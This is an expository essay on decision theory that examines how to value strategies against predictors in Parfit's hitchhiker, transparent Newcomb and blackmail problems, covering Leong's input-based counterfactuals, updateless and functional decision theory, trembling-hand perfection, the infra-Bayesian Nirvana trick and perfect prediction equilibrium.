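In the short game, player 1's earlier choice rules out the later one. A hitchhiker whose response is "don't pay" makes no earlier choice, but the driver predicts that response and doesn't take them to town. Reduced strategies omit only the responses that an agent's own earlier moves exclude, so they omit nothing here. If we deleted every unused response in the transparent Newcomb problem, (two, one) would become "take one box if empty". The strategy (one, one) also contains that entry, and an agent with that strategy gets a million dollars, so we couldn't tell from what remains whether the predictor would fill the box.

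The other difference is in which unused moves are allowed. Osborne and Rubinstein describe two people dividing two apples. One proposes a division, and the other accepts or rejects it. If it is rejected, neither gets anything. Suppose the second person's strategy is to reject any offer of fewer than two apples. The first person can then do no better than offer both, and this is a Nash equilibrium in which the rejections are never used. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium because the threat to reject isn't credible, since someone who has been offered one apple does better to accept.

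The refusal in the blackmail problem would fail the same test, since wiring $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000 once the letter has arrived. The refusal still works because the blackmailer acts on what the agent would do, not on what would be best for the agent after the letter arrives. Scoring whole strategies by EU(π) doesn't require each unused response to be the best one available if its observation occurred.

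### Fair problems

Everything above assumes that the environment responds only to an agent's strategy. In the formula, P(h | π) depends on the strategy π, not on how the agent arrives at its responses. Decision theorists call such a problem *fair*. According to the LessWrong article *fair problem class*, payoffs in a fair problem depend only on agents' choices and policies, not directly on their algorithms. For example, a problem that pays $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y is fair, but it would be unfair if it paid the $10 only to agents that chose X because it comes first in the alphabet.

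We can turn this into an environment where the formula fails. Suppose a machine reads each agent's source code before the agent faces the two transparent boxes. It puts $1,000,000 in the large box if the code picks whichever response comes first in the alphabet, and leaves the box empty otherwise. If the responses are called "one" and "two", an alphabetical agent has the strategy (one, one) and gets $1,000,000. An agent that arrives at (one, one) by calculating expected utilities gets nothing. The same strategy has two different payoffs, so EU(one, one) is undefined. In *A Short Note on UDT*, Leong allows for cases like this, where only agents with particular source code can get into some situation, and says that UDT isn't designed to solve them.

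People who complain that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality treat the predictor as unfair in much the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she looks only at what an agent will decide, not at how it reaches the decision, and that anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million. This seems a good answer to the charge that the predictor discriminates against a theory, but showing that taking one box is rational requires a separate argument.

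Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* counts a problem as fair to UDT if the payoff depends on the agent's behaviour given any kind of input. For an older theory that updates on its observations, a problem is fair only if the payoff depends on the agent's behaviour given the inputs it actually received. The blackmail problem meets the broader condition but not the narrower one, because an agent that refuses blackmail benefits from its response to a letter it never receives.

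Yudkowsky and Soares informally require that the outcome depend only on the agent's behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They would therefore call it unfair if a mind reader paid $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which the agent may never face. Under Arbital's broader condition, taking both boxes is just a response to another input. The formula can also handle this case if O includes Newcomb's problem as an observation. Whether the mind reader is unfair therefore depends partly on what counts as part of the same decision problem.

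Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, a game might punish anyone who takes the same action as a copy of Fiona, their name for an agent that follows functional decision theory. The game looks fair because its rule depends only on actions. But Fiona always does what her copy does, so she loses whatever her strategy is, while an agent that reasons differently might win with the same strategy that loses for her. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to compare her result with another agent's result against a copy of *itself*, but they don't know a principled way to convert one game into the other.

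Predictors with limited abilities raise a similar difficulty. The LessWrong post *is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* accepts that Newcomb's problem is fair because the prediction depends only on the decision, but doubts that the same defence works for a variant in which the agent can simulate the predictor. A predictor who can't run the agent's code has to work out what it will do some other way, and she may find one program much easier to predict than another that gives exactly the same responses. The driver in the desert could have this problem too. When we gave her an accuracy of 99%, we assumed that it was the same for everyone with the same strategy. If she judges by faces, she may leave behind an honest passenger who looks shifty and give the ride to an equally honest one who looks trustworthy. The strategy "pay in town" then has no single expected utility unless we also specify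 the passenger's face.

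## What does the predictor predict about an agent that can never be in the situation?

A driver leaves an agent in the desert because she predicts that it wouldn't pay her once in town. If her predictions are perfect, no such agent ever reaches town, so her prediction doesn't seem to be about any event. Leong wrote *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* to work out what she is predicting.

If a non-payer is in town with a perfect driver, it both pays and doesn't pay. In classical logic, we can infer "it pays or it burns down the bank" from "it pays", because an "or" statement is true whenever its first half is true. Since it doesn't pay, it burns down the bank. The same steps would prove any other statement, which is why logicians call this the *principle of explosion*. So if the driver asks what the non-payer does in town, every answer follows from the assumption that it is there.

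Philosophers have the same trouble with *counterpossibles*, which are "if" sentences about impossible things. Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, compares the claim that whales would behave differently if they were fish with the claim that they would behave just as they do now. Whales are mammals by nature and presumably couldn't have been fish, so the orthodox theory, which makes every conditional with an impossible "if" clause true, makes both claims true even though they seem to conflict. On that theory, "if the non-payer were in town, it would pay" and "if the non-payer were in town, it wouldn't pay" are also both true, so the driver can't use either.

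Leong considers two quick repairs. One is to give the driver a tiny chance of error, but an agent may reasonably want to treat a perfect driver differently from a nearly perfect one. The other is to have her predict whether it is logically coherent for the agent to be in town. She can then stop whenever it is, knowing that she will get her money. But it is unclear what about an agent would make its presence in town incoherent. Leong doubts that a commitment to refuse payment in an impossible situation could do so, because such a commitment may not mean anything. All contradictory situations also have the same logical consequences, so nothing would distinguish a commitment about one from a commitment about another.

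### Leong's construction

Leong's own solution separates what the agent receives from the state of the world it is in. It starts with a set W of *world models with holes*. Each model lists facts about the world but leaves out how the hitchhiker decides. The facts concern the time t (0 when the agent meets the driver, 1 afterwards), the agent's location, the driver's prediction, the agent's act and its utility. The problem statement supplies rules that connect these facts, such as "at t = 1 the agent is in town if the prediction is 'pay'".

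There is also a set O of *observation sequences*, with at least one for each world model. Leong includes the problem statement in every sequence, as if an oracle had told the agent the rules. The hitchhiker problem has three models and three sequences:

| World model | Prediction | Act | Utility | What the agent observes after the problem statement | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁: desert, t = 0 | depends on the agent | none yet | 0 | o₁: desert | 1 |
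| w₂: town, t = 1 | pay | depends on the agent | −50 or 0 | o₂: desert, then town | 2 |
| w₃: desert, t = 1 | don't pay | none | −1,000,000 | o₃: desert, then still desert | 3 |

The next component is a *fact-derivation algorithm* f, which is the same for every agent. It works out which model an observation sequence points to but returns only that model's identifier, a whole number, so f(o₂) = 2. A separate function m turns an identifier back into a model, so m(2) = w₂.

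The agent's *decision algorithm* d takes the identifier and returns an act. Leong writes d₂ for the algorithm that always pays and d₃ for the one that never pays (these subscripts are unrelated to those of the world models). A complete description of d₃ in town would contain a contradiction, so anything would follow from it. But d₃ receives only the number 2, which contains no contradiction, so it can return "don't pay".

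In the general definition, let o be an observation sequence that an agent with algorithm d₀ can receive but an agent with algorithm d₁ can't. Then w = m(f(o)) is a consistent world when the agent in it has d₀. Leong defines what d₁ would do in w as d₁(f(o)). A perfect predictor always predicts this value for an agent that can't be in the situation, and predicts what the agent does there for one that can.

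To predict the non-payer, the driver uses o₂, the sequence that payers receive in town. The first step gives f(o₂) = 2 and the second gives d₃(2) = "don't pay". She therefore predicts "don't pay", the location rule keeps the agent in the desert, and the history ends in w₃ with −1,000,000. For the payer, the second step gives d₂(2) = "pay", so the driver takes the agent to town. There the agent actually receives o₂, the same two steps give "pay", and it ends up with −50.

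In the earlier notation, applying f and then d gives a strategy, π(o) = d(f(o)). The driver's calculation is the call `strategy("town")` in the first line of the world program. Leong's construction explains why that call is legitimate even when the agent never gets to town.

### Inputs and situations

The construction works because an input can represent an impossible situation without being impossible itself. A chess program that always opens by advancing its king's pawn will never, as White, be in a game that it began with the queen's pawn. But anyone can give the program a position from such a game, and it will produce a move. The position is the input, and the impossible situation is a game in which the program reached that position after opening with the queen's pawn.

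Leong concludes that it is meaningful to ask what an agent would do on receiving an impossible input, though not what it would do in an impossible situation. Even a crash counts as a response. A hitchhiker that crashes on the input "town" hands over no money, so the driver can treat it as one that won't pay.

This also gives meaning to the commitment that looked empty before. An agent that commits to not paying in town commits to responding in a certain way to a certain sequence of observations. If d₃ received o₂, it would know that its model of the world rules this out, but the model could be wrong. For instance, the driver might not be perfect.

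It matters that the observations include the problem statement, because an agent might pay a perfect driver and refuse one who is right 99% of the time, or the other way round. If the input were only the word "town", the agent couldn't distinguish the two cases and would have to respond to both in the same way. Including the driver's accuracy makes them two different inputs, and a perfect driver has to predict the agent's response to the one that describes her as perfect.

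### The same idea in updateless decision theory

Leong later reread the description of updateless decision theory (UDT) and added a note to the post saying that the theory already does something very similar. His second post, *A Short Note on UDT*, argues that readers easily miss how important it is that UDT maps *inputs* to outputs. According to the post, a map from *situations* to outputs would run into the principle of explosion.

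Leong's approach still differs from UDT. His f maps an observation sequence to a single world model, and each model has to be consistent for at least some agents. UDT instead uses the "mathematical intuition" described earlier, which assigns probabilities to the ways the world's programs might run. Leong also has an imaginary oracle give the agent the rules of the problem. He notes in the comments on the second post that UDT's input contains only real observations, and that the mathematical intuition has to supply the rest.

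UDT's version is more convenient for working out a strategy's expected utility, because it handles uncertainty and doesn't need the identifiers. Leong's more modest claim for his own version is that it makes two things explicit. The map has entries for observations that would be contradictory for the agent to make, and a predictor in UDT predicts responses to inputs that represent situations, without having to consider the situations directly.

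### Two ways into town

One potential problem Leong mentions is that several observation sequences might lead to the same world model. Suppose the driver can enter town by the north road, past a church, or by the south road, past a market. The model w₂ records only that the agent is in town, so both sequences lead to it and f returns 2 for both. The decision algorithm receives only that number, so it can't respond differently to the two sequences.

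That is harmless if the agent ignores the scenery. But an agent could be built to pay if it has seen the church and keep the money if it has seen the market. The question "What would it do in town?" then has two answers. Leong's remedy is to include the details of the observations in the world model, even if they look irrelevant to the decision. Here w₂ splits into a northern and a southern model, each with its own identifier, and the driver can make a definite prediction about each.

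However, the problem statement then has to specify how she uses the two predictions. For the agent that pays only after seeing the church, at least three rules are possible:

- The driver picks a road by tossing a coin and stops only if the agent would pay after travelling that way. The agent's expected utility is −500,025.
- She stops only if the agent would pay whichever road they took. The agent gets −1,000,000.
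- She stops if the agent would pay after travelling by at least one of the roads, and takes that one. The agent gets −50.

The driver is a perfect predictor in all three cases, so the definition of a prediction holds. But the rule "she stops if it would pay in town" is incomplete, because it is adequate only for agents that respond the same way however they arrive in town. This is easier to see when the strategy is written as a function of the observation, since each way of arriving then has its own entry.

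### Responses to an input that the agent thinks is impossible

An agent convinced that it will never see the town might think its response to seeing the town has no consequences, and choose one on a whim. The driver's prediction would then seem to depend on an arbitrary choice.

If the agent's whim is to pay, the driver predicts this, stops, and takes the agent to town, so the agent was wrong to think it would never get there. If the whim is to refuse, the agent stays in the desert and was right. So an agent facing a perfect driver can be right about never reaching town only if its response is something other than paying. It can still choose arbitrarily among the other responses, since refusing politely, running away and crashing all lead to −1,000,000.

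The response may be arbitrary, but the driver still has good reason to act on it. A more serious danger is that she uses the wrong input. Suppose she imagines the town with its clock stopped, while the clock in the real town is running. An agent that notices the clock could pay when it is stopped and refuse when it is running. The driver would predict payment, bring the agent to town and get nothing.

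The definition needs d₀, an agent that can be in the situation, because the predictor has to use the observations that such an agent would receive there. This requirement also limits the definition to conditionally consistent observations. If the driver only ever charges $50, no agent receives a demand for $1,000 from her, so there is no d₀ to supply the input. A strategy can still contain a response to such a demand, but Leong's definition doesn't make that response a prediction about any situation.

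### Can we reason about impossible situations directly?

In the discussion under the first post, one reader objected to the word "meaningless", arguing that if an impossible input represents an impossible situation, and we can work out what the agent does with the input, then we can reason about the situation. Leong granted that the word might be too strong, but argued that all impossible situations are logically equivalent, so an agent that worked directly on them could have only one response to all of them, even across different problems. For example, it would have to treat being a non-payer in town exactly like being a two-boxer in front of a full box.

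The reader replied that this follows only if the agent has lost track of where each description came from. That is correct, but it leaves little difference between the two positions. To tell two contradictory descriptions apart, an agent must use something besides their logical consequences, such as their wording, and a description with a particular wording is an input in Leong's sense.

Another way to avoid explosion is to change the logic. In a *paraconsistent* logic, a contradiction doesn't imply everything, so one could suppose that the non-payer is in town and draw only some conclusions. In the comments on *A Short Note on UDT*, Leong objects that this assumes the agent can represent paraconsistent situations, which not every agent can. He also expects that there are several such logics, and that any reason for preferring one would ultimately come from how agents respond to inputs. Every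 real agent works on inputs, so he would start with those.

Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Under this theory, an agent supposes that a certain mathematical function returns a different output from its actual one. This supposition is mathematically false, so if we reason from it as in a proof by contradiction, anything follows, including that if the theory recommended taking both boxes, the second box would contain a round square. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't suppose instead that it is *the kind of agent* that takes both boxes. Such agents are possible, so no contradiction arises.

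Leong's driver does something similar when she compares d₂ with d₃, since both are possible algorithms. A separate difficulty is that an agent that knows it runs d₂ would still have to make sense of supposing that it runs d₃.

Schwarz rejects the theory, but one of his arguments also supports the move from acts to outputs. In the blackmail problem, refusing to pay is supposed to be good because agents that refuse are less likely to get the letter. This evaluates the act of refusing by looking at cases in which no letter comes and the agent never refuses. But it is trivially true that if the agent refused, it would refuse, so those cases can't be what would happen if it refused. Schwarz therefore recommends supposing that the theory *outputs* "refuse" for this problem, and dropping claims about what would happen if the agent performed the act. The output for an input can be "refuse" even if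 the agent never refuses.

### Are observations only labels?

A commenter on the second post worried that the proposal turns observations into mere indexes for looking up entries in a table. Observations normally tell an agent something about the world. If we ignore that, we throw away useful understanding, and may find it hard to say how much the situations behind the observations matter morally.

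Leong replied that he uses observations as indexes only for agents that can't be in the situation. Any agent that can be in town takes o₂ to mean that it is in town. When the driver applies o₂ to a non-payer, she uses an input that already means "in town", so the index is not arbitrary.

This answer works well for prediction, because the driver needs only the non-payer's output. The non-payer doesn't have to understand what the number 2 stands for. But an agent choosing a strategy needs to know more than that 2 is one of its possible inputs. It also needs to know that agents that return "pay" for this input get to town and that the others don't. Otherwise it has no reason to prefer "pay" to "don't pay". In UDT this knowledge comes from the world program or the mathematical intuition, not from the table of responses.

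The commenter also thought Leong had read the hitchhiker problem in an unusual way. On the usual reading, the desert and the town are separate scenes, and we can consider the agent in either one regardless of what happens in the other. We can then imagine an agent in town that remembers the driver predicting it wouldn't pay and leaving it in the desert. This scene is impossible, but we can still locate the agent in it and ask what depends on its decision. The commenter found Leong's method easier to describe but harder to apply to unexpected examples. Leong asked why, since UDT already seemed to use the same method, and got no answer.

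### The agent inside the prediction

An agent can't safely assume that any situation it finds itself in is possible, although Leong suggests in his first post that it must be. The reader who objected to "meaningless" pointed out that an agent in an impossible situation would see the same things and wrongly draw the same conclusion. The mistake can have real effects if a predictor acts on what the agent would do there.

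Suppose the driver makes her prediction by running a copy of the agent's program on o₂. A non-payer's copy reasons that it is already in town, so the driver can no longer leave it behind and it should keep its money. If the driver is a perfect predictor, this reasoning occurs only in her simulation, where its premise is false, and it leads her to leave the real agent in the desert.

In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, Leong partly accepts the idea that an agent that sees the town should think it might be the simulation. He proposes replacing "the agent sees a full box" with "the agent sees a full box, or the predictor simulates it seeing one". But he thinks people who say that the agent could actually be in the simulation are confused. To predict someone's decision, a predictor may need to simulate only the parts of their mind that make decisions,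 not everything else that makes them who they are.

One reader answered with a short computer program in which the predictor shows a simulated full box to a simulated two-boxer, who can take both boxes without contradiction. Leong didn't object to the program, but he argued that in the problem as usually stated, *you* see the full box, and that changing this to "you or a simulation of you" needs a justification. The reader then agreed that Leong was justifying what people were already doing.

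Another reader doubted that there is a sharp line between an agent and a simulation of it, because one could replace a brain's neurons with tiny machines one at a time and then gradually move the brain into software. Leong replied with the example of someone selling a CD as autographed by Michael Jackson. If the seller forged the signature, the seller has lied, even if the forgery matches a real signature atom for atom. An observer who could see the whole history of the universe would be able to tell the two apart.

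The driver needs the copy to respond as the agent would, whether or not the copy *is* the agent. Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) notes that a predictor might instead work out the agent's action by high-level reasoning, without a complete simulation. In that case no simulated agent sees a town or a box, so an agent in town couldn't be a simulated one. The agent's response to the input "town" is the same with or without a simulation, so the definition in terms of inputs covers predictors that the simulation explanation doesn't.

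### When the contradiction comes from the agent's own reasoning

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* also applies the definition to the transparent Newcomb problem, by having the predictor simulate the agent's response to an input that represents a full box. In the comments, a reader raised the new difficulty that an agent may learn how it will act from its own reasoning instead of from outside input.

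In the reader's example, a predictor cooks dinner for the agent and serves only dishes it predicts the agent will eat. If there are no such dishes, the agent gets nothing. An agent that dislikes pudding should refuse pudding, because then the predictor never serves it any. Yet an agent served pudding can infer from the rules that it will eat the pudding. Leong would say that the agent responds to the *input* "pudding" by refusing. The reader thought it was literally true that the agent wouldn't eat pudding, and that there was no need to replace the situation with an input.

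The agent at least observes the pudding. The reader also mentioned algorithms that follow a "chicken rule": if they ever prove that they will take a certain action, they take a different one. Such an algorithm never finds a proof like this if its proofs are reliable. Its code still contains a response to finding one, and that response affects what it can prove. But the proof would be produced by the agent's own thinking rather than observed. In Leong's construction, f is the same for every agent and is applied before the decision algorithm starts, so there is no identifier for "I have just proved that I will take both boxes".

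If we added such states to the list of observations, agents would no longer share a single set of possible observations, because agents that reason differently pass through different states. The table would then describe how an agent thinks as well as how it responds. The construction is therefore best suited to contradictions between an agent's response and something it sees.

Leong hoped to extend his method to questions such as what would happen if the 1000th digit of pi were even. We can give an agent the sentence "the 1000th digit of pi is even" whatever the digit is, and its response will be definite. But Leong admits that this gives few hints about how to solve such problems in general. We can't learn from that response what else would be different if the digit were different. The driver in the desert doesn't need to know this, because she only wants to know whether the agent would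 pay.

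## What other ways are there to value a strategy that avoids the situation?

Leong gives "never pays in town" a meaning by looking up the non-payer's response to an input they never receive. Leong considered and set aside a simpler alternative, letting the driver make occasional mistakes so that non-payers sometimes reach town.

### A driver who makes mistakes

We found that never paying is worth −999,900 if the driver picks up anyone on one draw in 10,000. As the chance of a mistake shrinks to zero, this value approaches −1,000,000. We can treat that limit as the value of never paying when the driver is perfect, and it matches the figure from the world program.

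Paying was already the better strategy with a driver who is right 51% of the time. To find the exact threshold, let q be the probability that she predicts correctly, and assume that it is the same for payers and non-payers. Then

$$EU(\text{pay})=-50q-1{,}000{,}000(1-q),\qquad EU(\text{don't pay})=-1{,}000{,}000q$$

Paying is better when the left-hand value is larger, which simplifies to

$$1{,}999{,}950\,q>1{,}000{,}000,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>0.5000125$$

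If the driver just tosses a coin, q is 0.5 and paying loses 25 on average.

If the fare is c and the loss from staying in the desert is D, the threshold accuracy is D/(2D − c). The same formula applies to the transparent Newcomb problem, where D is the $1,000,000 and c is the $1,000 that a one-boxer gives up, so the predictor's accuracy must be above about 0.50025.

Accuracy is a slightly misleading measure, because whether paying is better depends on how much more often the driver stops for payers than for non-payers. If she stops for 2% of payers and 1% of non-payers, she misjudges almost every payer, but paying is still better, at −980,001 against −990,000. At these stakes, paying is better if a payer's chance of a lift exceeds a non-payer's by more than about one part in 20,000.

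The best argument for this method is that nobody ever knows a driver to be perfect. A driver who is right 99.99% of the time has an even chance of making about 6,900 predictions in a row without a mistake, so even a long record of success wouldn't prove perfection. If every real driver is fallible, the contradiction about non-payers in town never arises.

The method fails, however, for the agents behind Leong's objection, which treat perfect and nearly perfect drivers differently. One such agent pays only drivers it believes to be perfect. With a perfect driver, it gets −50. If the driver instead mistakenly picks up one non-payer in 10,000, and the agent is told this, it refuses to pay and its value falls to −999,900. The agent refuses at every error rate above zero, so its value approaches −1,000,000 as the error rate approaches zero. That limit is badly wrong for an agent that a perfect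 driver would rescue.

We can fix this by making the driver fallible while the agent's observation still describes her as perfect. The agent then pays at every error rate, and the limit is −50. But the agent's information about the driver is now false, and the calculation uses a non-payer's response to "I am in town with a perfect driver", as Leong's input-based answer does, only with a small probability attached.

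### Selten's trembling hand

The economist Reinhard Selten introduced a similar device into game theory in 1975. He supposed that every player's hand might tremble, so that each available move has at least a tiny probability. Play then reaches every point in the game with some probability, so every response has some chance of being used. A *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* is a limit of equilibria of these games as the probability of a tremble goes to zero.

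This rules out the empty threat in the apple-dividing game. If the first person sometimes offers one apple by mistake, a second person who rejects such offers sometimes goes without an apple they could have had.

In the hitchhiker problem, however, refusing to pay does better under Selten's trembles. Players in his games take the other players' strategies as fixed when choosing their own. Suppose the driver stops with probability s, whatever the agent would do in town. The expected value of refusing is then 50 × s higher than that of paying. If s is zero the two strategies tie, and if s is 0.0001 refusing is ahead by 0.005. A driver who wants her fare expects the agent to refuse, so she stops only by mistake.

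The fallible predictor and the trembling driver can bring non-payers to town equally often, but paying is the better strategy with the predictor and not paying is better with the driver. In both cases, the mistakes only give the agent's response in town a chance to occur. Paying is worthwhile with the fallible predictor because it raises the chance of a lift, which it doesn't do with the trembling driver.

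### The Nirvana trick

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision for agents whose hypotheses all fail to describe the world exactly. Each hypothesis allows a set of environments or probability distributions instead of just one, and the agent chooses the strategy with the best worst case. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) describes how such an agent can handle predictors using only environments that depend on its actions and not directly on its strategy.

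One way is called the *Nirvana trick*. Each strategy that the predictor might attribute to the agent has a separate environment, with that prediction fixed in advance. If the agent ever acts against the fixed prediction, it gets an enormous or infinite reward, called Nirvana. The reward is meant to stop an environment with a wrong prediction from being the worst case, and the agent doesn't expect to collect it.

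Here is the calculation for the original Newcomb problem, where the large box is opaque:

| The agent takes | Fixed prediction: one box | Fixed prediction: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | 1,000,000 | Nirvana | 1,000,000 |
| both boxes | Nirvana | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each strategy's worst case is the environment that predicts it correctly. The agent therefore takes one box, although neither environment looks at its strategy.

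With a perfect driver, the same calculation for the hitchhiker fails:

| The agent's strategy | Fixed prediction: pays | Fixed prediction: doesn't pay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | −50 | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
| don't pay | Nirvana | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |

The problem is in the top row. If the driver wrongly predicts that an agent that would pay won't, she leaves it in the desert. The agent would prove her wrong by paying in town, but it never gets there, so it never reaches Nirvana. Both strategies have the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to pay.

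This problem goes away if the driver picks up one passenger in 10,000 regardless of her prediction. If she wrongly predicts that a payer won't pay, the payer now has a 0.0001 chance of reaching town and paying, which contradicts the prediction and brings an infinite reward. The expected value is therefore infinite, so this environment is no longer the payer's worst case. The payer's worst case rises to −50, while the non-payer's is −999,900.

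If Nirvana is worth a finite amount R, a wrongly predicted payer expects 0.0001R − 999,900, which is below −50 unless R is at least about 10 billion. With a smaller positive reward, paying still scores best in this example, but its score is too low because the worst case still includes a wrong prediction.

An infinite reward doesn't work for agents that randomise, because an agent that tosses a coin in town could contradict either prediction and so collect the reward. Diffractor and Kosoy therefore allow only deterministic strategies. An agent that wants to randomise has to use a device in the environment, and the theory doesn't assume that the device is fair or that predictors can't read it.

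### Pseudocausality

Diffractor's *Belief Functions And Decision Theory* (2020) illustrates the failure using transparent boxes. Suppose an agent would take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, but the fixed prediction is that it always takes both. The agent finds the large box empty and takes both, as predicted, so its response to a full box is never observed.

Diffractor calls the condition that excludes such cases *pseudocausality*. If one strategy allows a probability distribution over histories, and a second strategy would act the same way throughout those histories, then the second must allow that distribution too. The hitchhiker problem violates this condition. A non-payer can end up in the desert, and a payer would act the same way in that history, because the hitchhiker has no decision to make before reaching town. Pseudocausality therefore requires that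 a payer could end up in the desert too, but a driver who predicts perfectly never leaves a payer there.

The condition can still hold when prediction is perfect. In the blackmail problem from earlier, the agent loses nothing if the blackmailer expects it to refuse, because she then sends no letter. If she expects it to pay, an agent that pays loses $1,000 and an agent that refuses contradicts the prediction. The worst cases are −1,000 for paying and 0 for refusing, so the trick correctly recommends refusing.

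Diffractor explains the difference by what the agent gains from accepting a local loss. Refusing blackmail makes a bad situation worse in order to prevent it. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to give in, the agent gets blackmailed and can prove the predictor wrong by refusing. Paying the driver makes a good situation slightly worse in order to make it possible, and if the driver wrongly predicts that the agent won't pay, the agent never gets the chance to.

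*Belief Functions And Decision Theory* offers several ways to deal with a perfect predictor:

- The agent sometimes does the opposite of what it intends, and the predictor knows when this will happen. A driver who thinks that the agent intends to refuse will then sometimes pick it up because she expects it to pay by accident. If the agent had really intended to pay, its intention contradicts her prediction and it reaches Nirvana.
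- The model marks the mistaken lift as possible but gives it an infinitesimal probability, written 0⁺. By convention, even this chance of Nirvana counts as infinitely good.
- The model drops the fixed environments and directly assigns "reaches town and pays" to payers and "stays in the desert" to non-payers.

The last of these works without a Nirvana reward. Diffractor proves that if there is only one environment and it depends on the strategy, this direct method recommends the same strategies as updateless decision theory. This agreement is reassuring, but it also means that the method, like the formula for EU(π), assumes that non-payers stay in the desert.

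### A newer version of the trick

According to its page, the 2020 series uses notation that is now obsolete, and a newer series by Brittany Gelb is the recommended introduction. Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) replaces the infinite reward with missing probability. When an agent acts against the fixed prediction, that branch ends and its probability is left out of the total. Gelb interprets the missing amount as the probability of a logical contradiction.

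Gelb also gives a newer definition of pseudocausality. Let C(π\*) be the set of histories in which every act agrees with strategy π\*, whatever the agent observes. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal strategy π\* such that, for every strategy π,

$$\{h:P(h\mid\pi)>0\}\subseteq C(\pi^*)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi\text{ is also optimal}$$

With a perfect driver, π\* is to pay. A non-payer's only possible history is being left in the desert. This history belongs to C(pay) because it contains no refusal, but never paying isn't optimal, so the condition fails. If the driver occasionally picks up a non-payer, the non-payer can also reach town and refuse to pay. That history is not in C(pay), so the condition holds.

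In this version, a small error doesn't fix the hitchhiker problem if the agent faces it only once. Gelb scores outcomes by a loss between 0 and 1, so we can count staying in the desert as 1, paying as 0.00005 and a free ride as 0. A payer whom the driver wrongly expects to refuse has a 0.9999 chance of staying in the desert, and the other 0.0001 adds nothing because it leads to a contradiction, so the expected loss is 0.9999. A non-payer's expected loss is also 0.9999 because its rare free ride has a loss of 0, so the two strategies still tie.

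If the agent faces the problem repeatedly, each wrong prediction removes a little more probability. Over two rounds, the payer's worst average loss is 0.9999², or about 0.9998, while the non-payer's stays at 0.9999. Over 100,000 rounds, the payer's loss falls to about 0.037. Gelb finds the same pattern in a noisy version of the transparent Newcomb problem, and states a general theorem that, for pseudocausal problems, strategies that are optimal in the model are also optimal in the real problem in the limit where the agent cares about more and more future rounds.

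A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asked roughly why the Nirvana trick is needed when updateless decision theory already recommends paying. The trick seems to me to add very little for an agent that already knows the driver's rule. It helps agents that have to learn what kind of problem they are in. Gelb shows that an agent that faces Newcomb's original problem repeatedly and has the right model among its hypotheses must converge to taking one box to do nearly as well as possible.

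*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent implemented for small problems, including Newcomb-like problems and simple repeated choices with a finite number of outcomes. A 2021 result by Bell and colleagues motivated this work. They showed that reinforcement learning programs, which learn from rewards, may fail to converge to the best strategy if they learn a value for each action and the environment depends on the strategy itself.

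### Perfect prediction equilibrium

Instead of assigning a value to a non-payer's visit to town, we could try to show that no such visit can be part of a correctly predicted history. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, develop this idea for games in which everyone correctly anticipates how the game will end. One of their examples has the same structure as the hitchhiker problem. Here it is with the agent's usual utilities and with the driver's payoffs taken from their example:

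```text
Driver
├── leaves the agent in the desert    driver 0, agent −1,000,000
└── takes the agent to town
    └── Agent
        ├── pays                      driver 1, agent −50
        └── doesn't pay               driver −1, agent 0
```

A *perfect prediction equilibrium* is a path to an outcome that the players would still bring about if they all knew in advance that it was coming. We find it by starting at the top of the tree and applying two rules at each point the game reaches:

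- **Preemption:** discard an outcome if the player whose turn it is has another move after which every remaining outcome is better for that player.
- **Rational choice:** if every remaining outcome after one move is better for that player than every remaining outcome after the other moves, the player makes that move.

Suppose everyone knows that the driver will take the agent to town and the agent won't pay. The driver would get −1, but she can get 0 by driving away, so she does, and the predicted history doesn't happen. Preemption therefore discards that history. The only remaining outcome in town is that the agent pays, which gives the driver 1. That is better than the 0 she gets for leaving the agent, so she stops and the agent pays.

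Ordinary backward reasoning gives the opposite result. It starts in town, where the agent refuses because it prefers 0 to −50, so the driver leaves. Fourny and colleagues prove that their method always selects exactly one outcome, and that no other outcome is better for both players. Their proof covers finite games without chance, where players see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between two outcomes.

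The driver's option of leaving helps to eliminate a history, although she never actually leaves. Fourny and colleagues defend this step by comparing the argument to a proof by contradiction. They assume that the agent gets a free ride and derive that the driver would have left, which contradicts the assumption. The assumption is therefore false, but it doesn't follow that the driver leaves.

### What the method assumes about choice

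The agent in town can still walk away with the money, but according to Fourny and colleagues, it rules this out. It reasons that if it were to refuse to pay, the driver would have predicted the refusal and left the agent in the desert, which is inconsistent with its being in town.

Fourny and colleagues argue that this leaves the agent free and doesn't require it to change the past. The only assumption is that the prediction would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem reject that assumption and regard the prediction as fixed. Fourny and colleagues consider both attitudes rational, and build their theory for players who all make the assumption and know that they all make it.

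This is stronger than assuming the driver happens to be right, because she must also be right about choices the agent doesn't make. Fourny's *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (2018) calls the assumption "necessary knowledge of strategies" and credits the underlying idea to Jean-Pierre Dupuy.

The method is seriously limited for our purposes because it defines strategies only along the history it picks out. Away from that history, it doesn't even assume that players are rational. It can therefore explain why two players who reason this way end up in town with the fare paid, but it gives no value to the strategy "never pay". It also doesn't settle what the driver should do about a stranger who may not reason this way.

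This limitation changes the recommendation in the blackmail problem. We can treat the blackmailer as a player who gets 0 if she does nothing, 1,000 if the agent pays and −1,000,000 if it refuses. If she foresaw a refusal, she would do nothing, so preemption discards the history in which she sends the letter and the agent refuses. She then compares 0 with 1,000 and sends the letter, and the agent pays.

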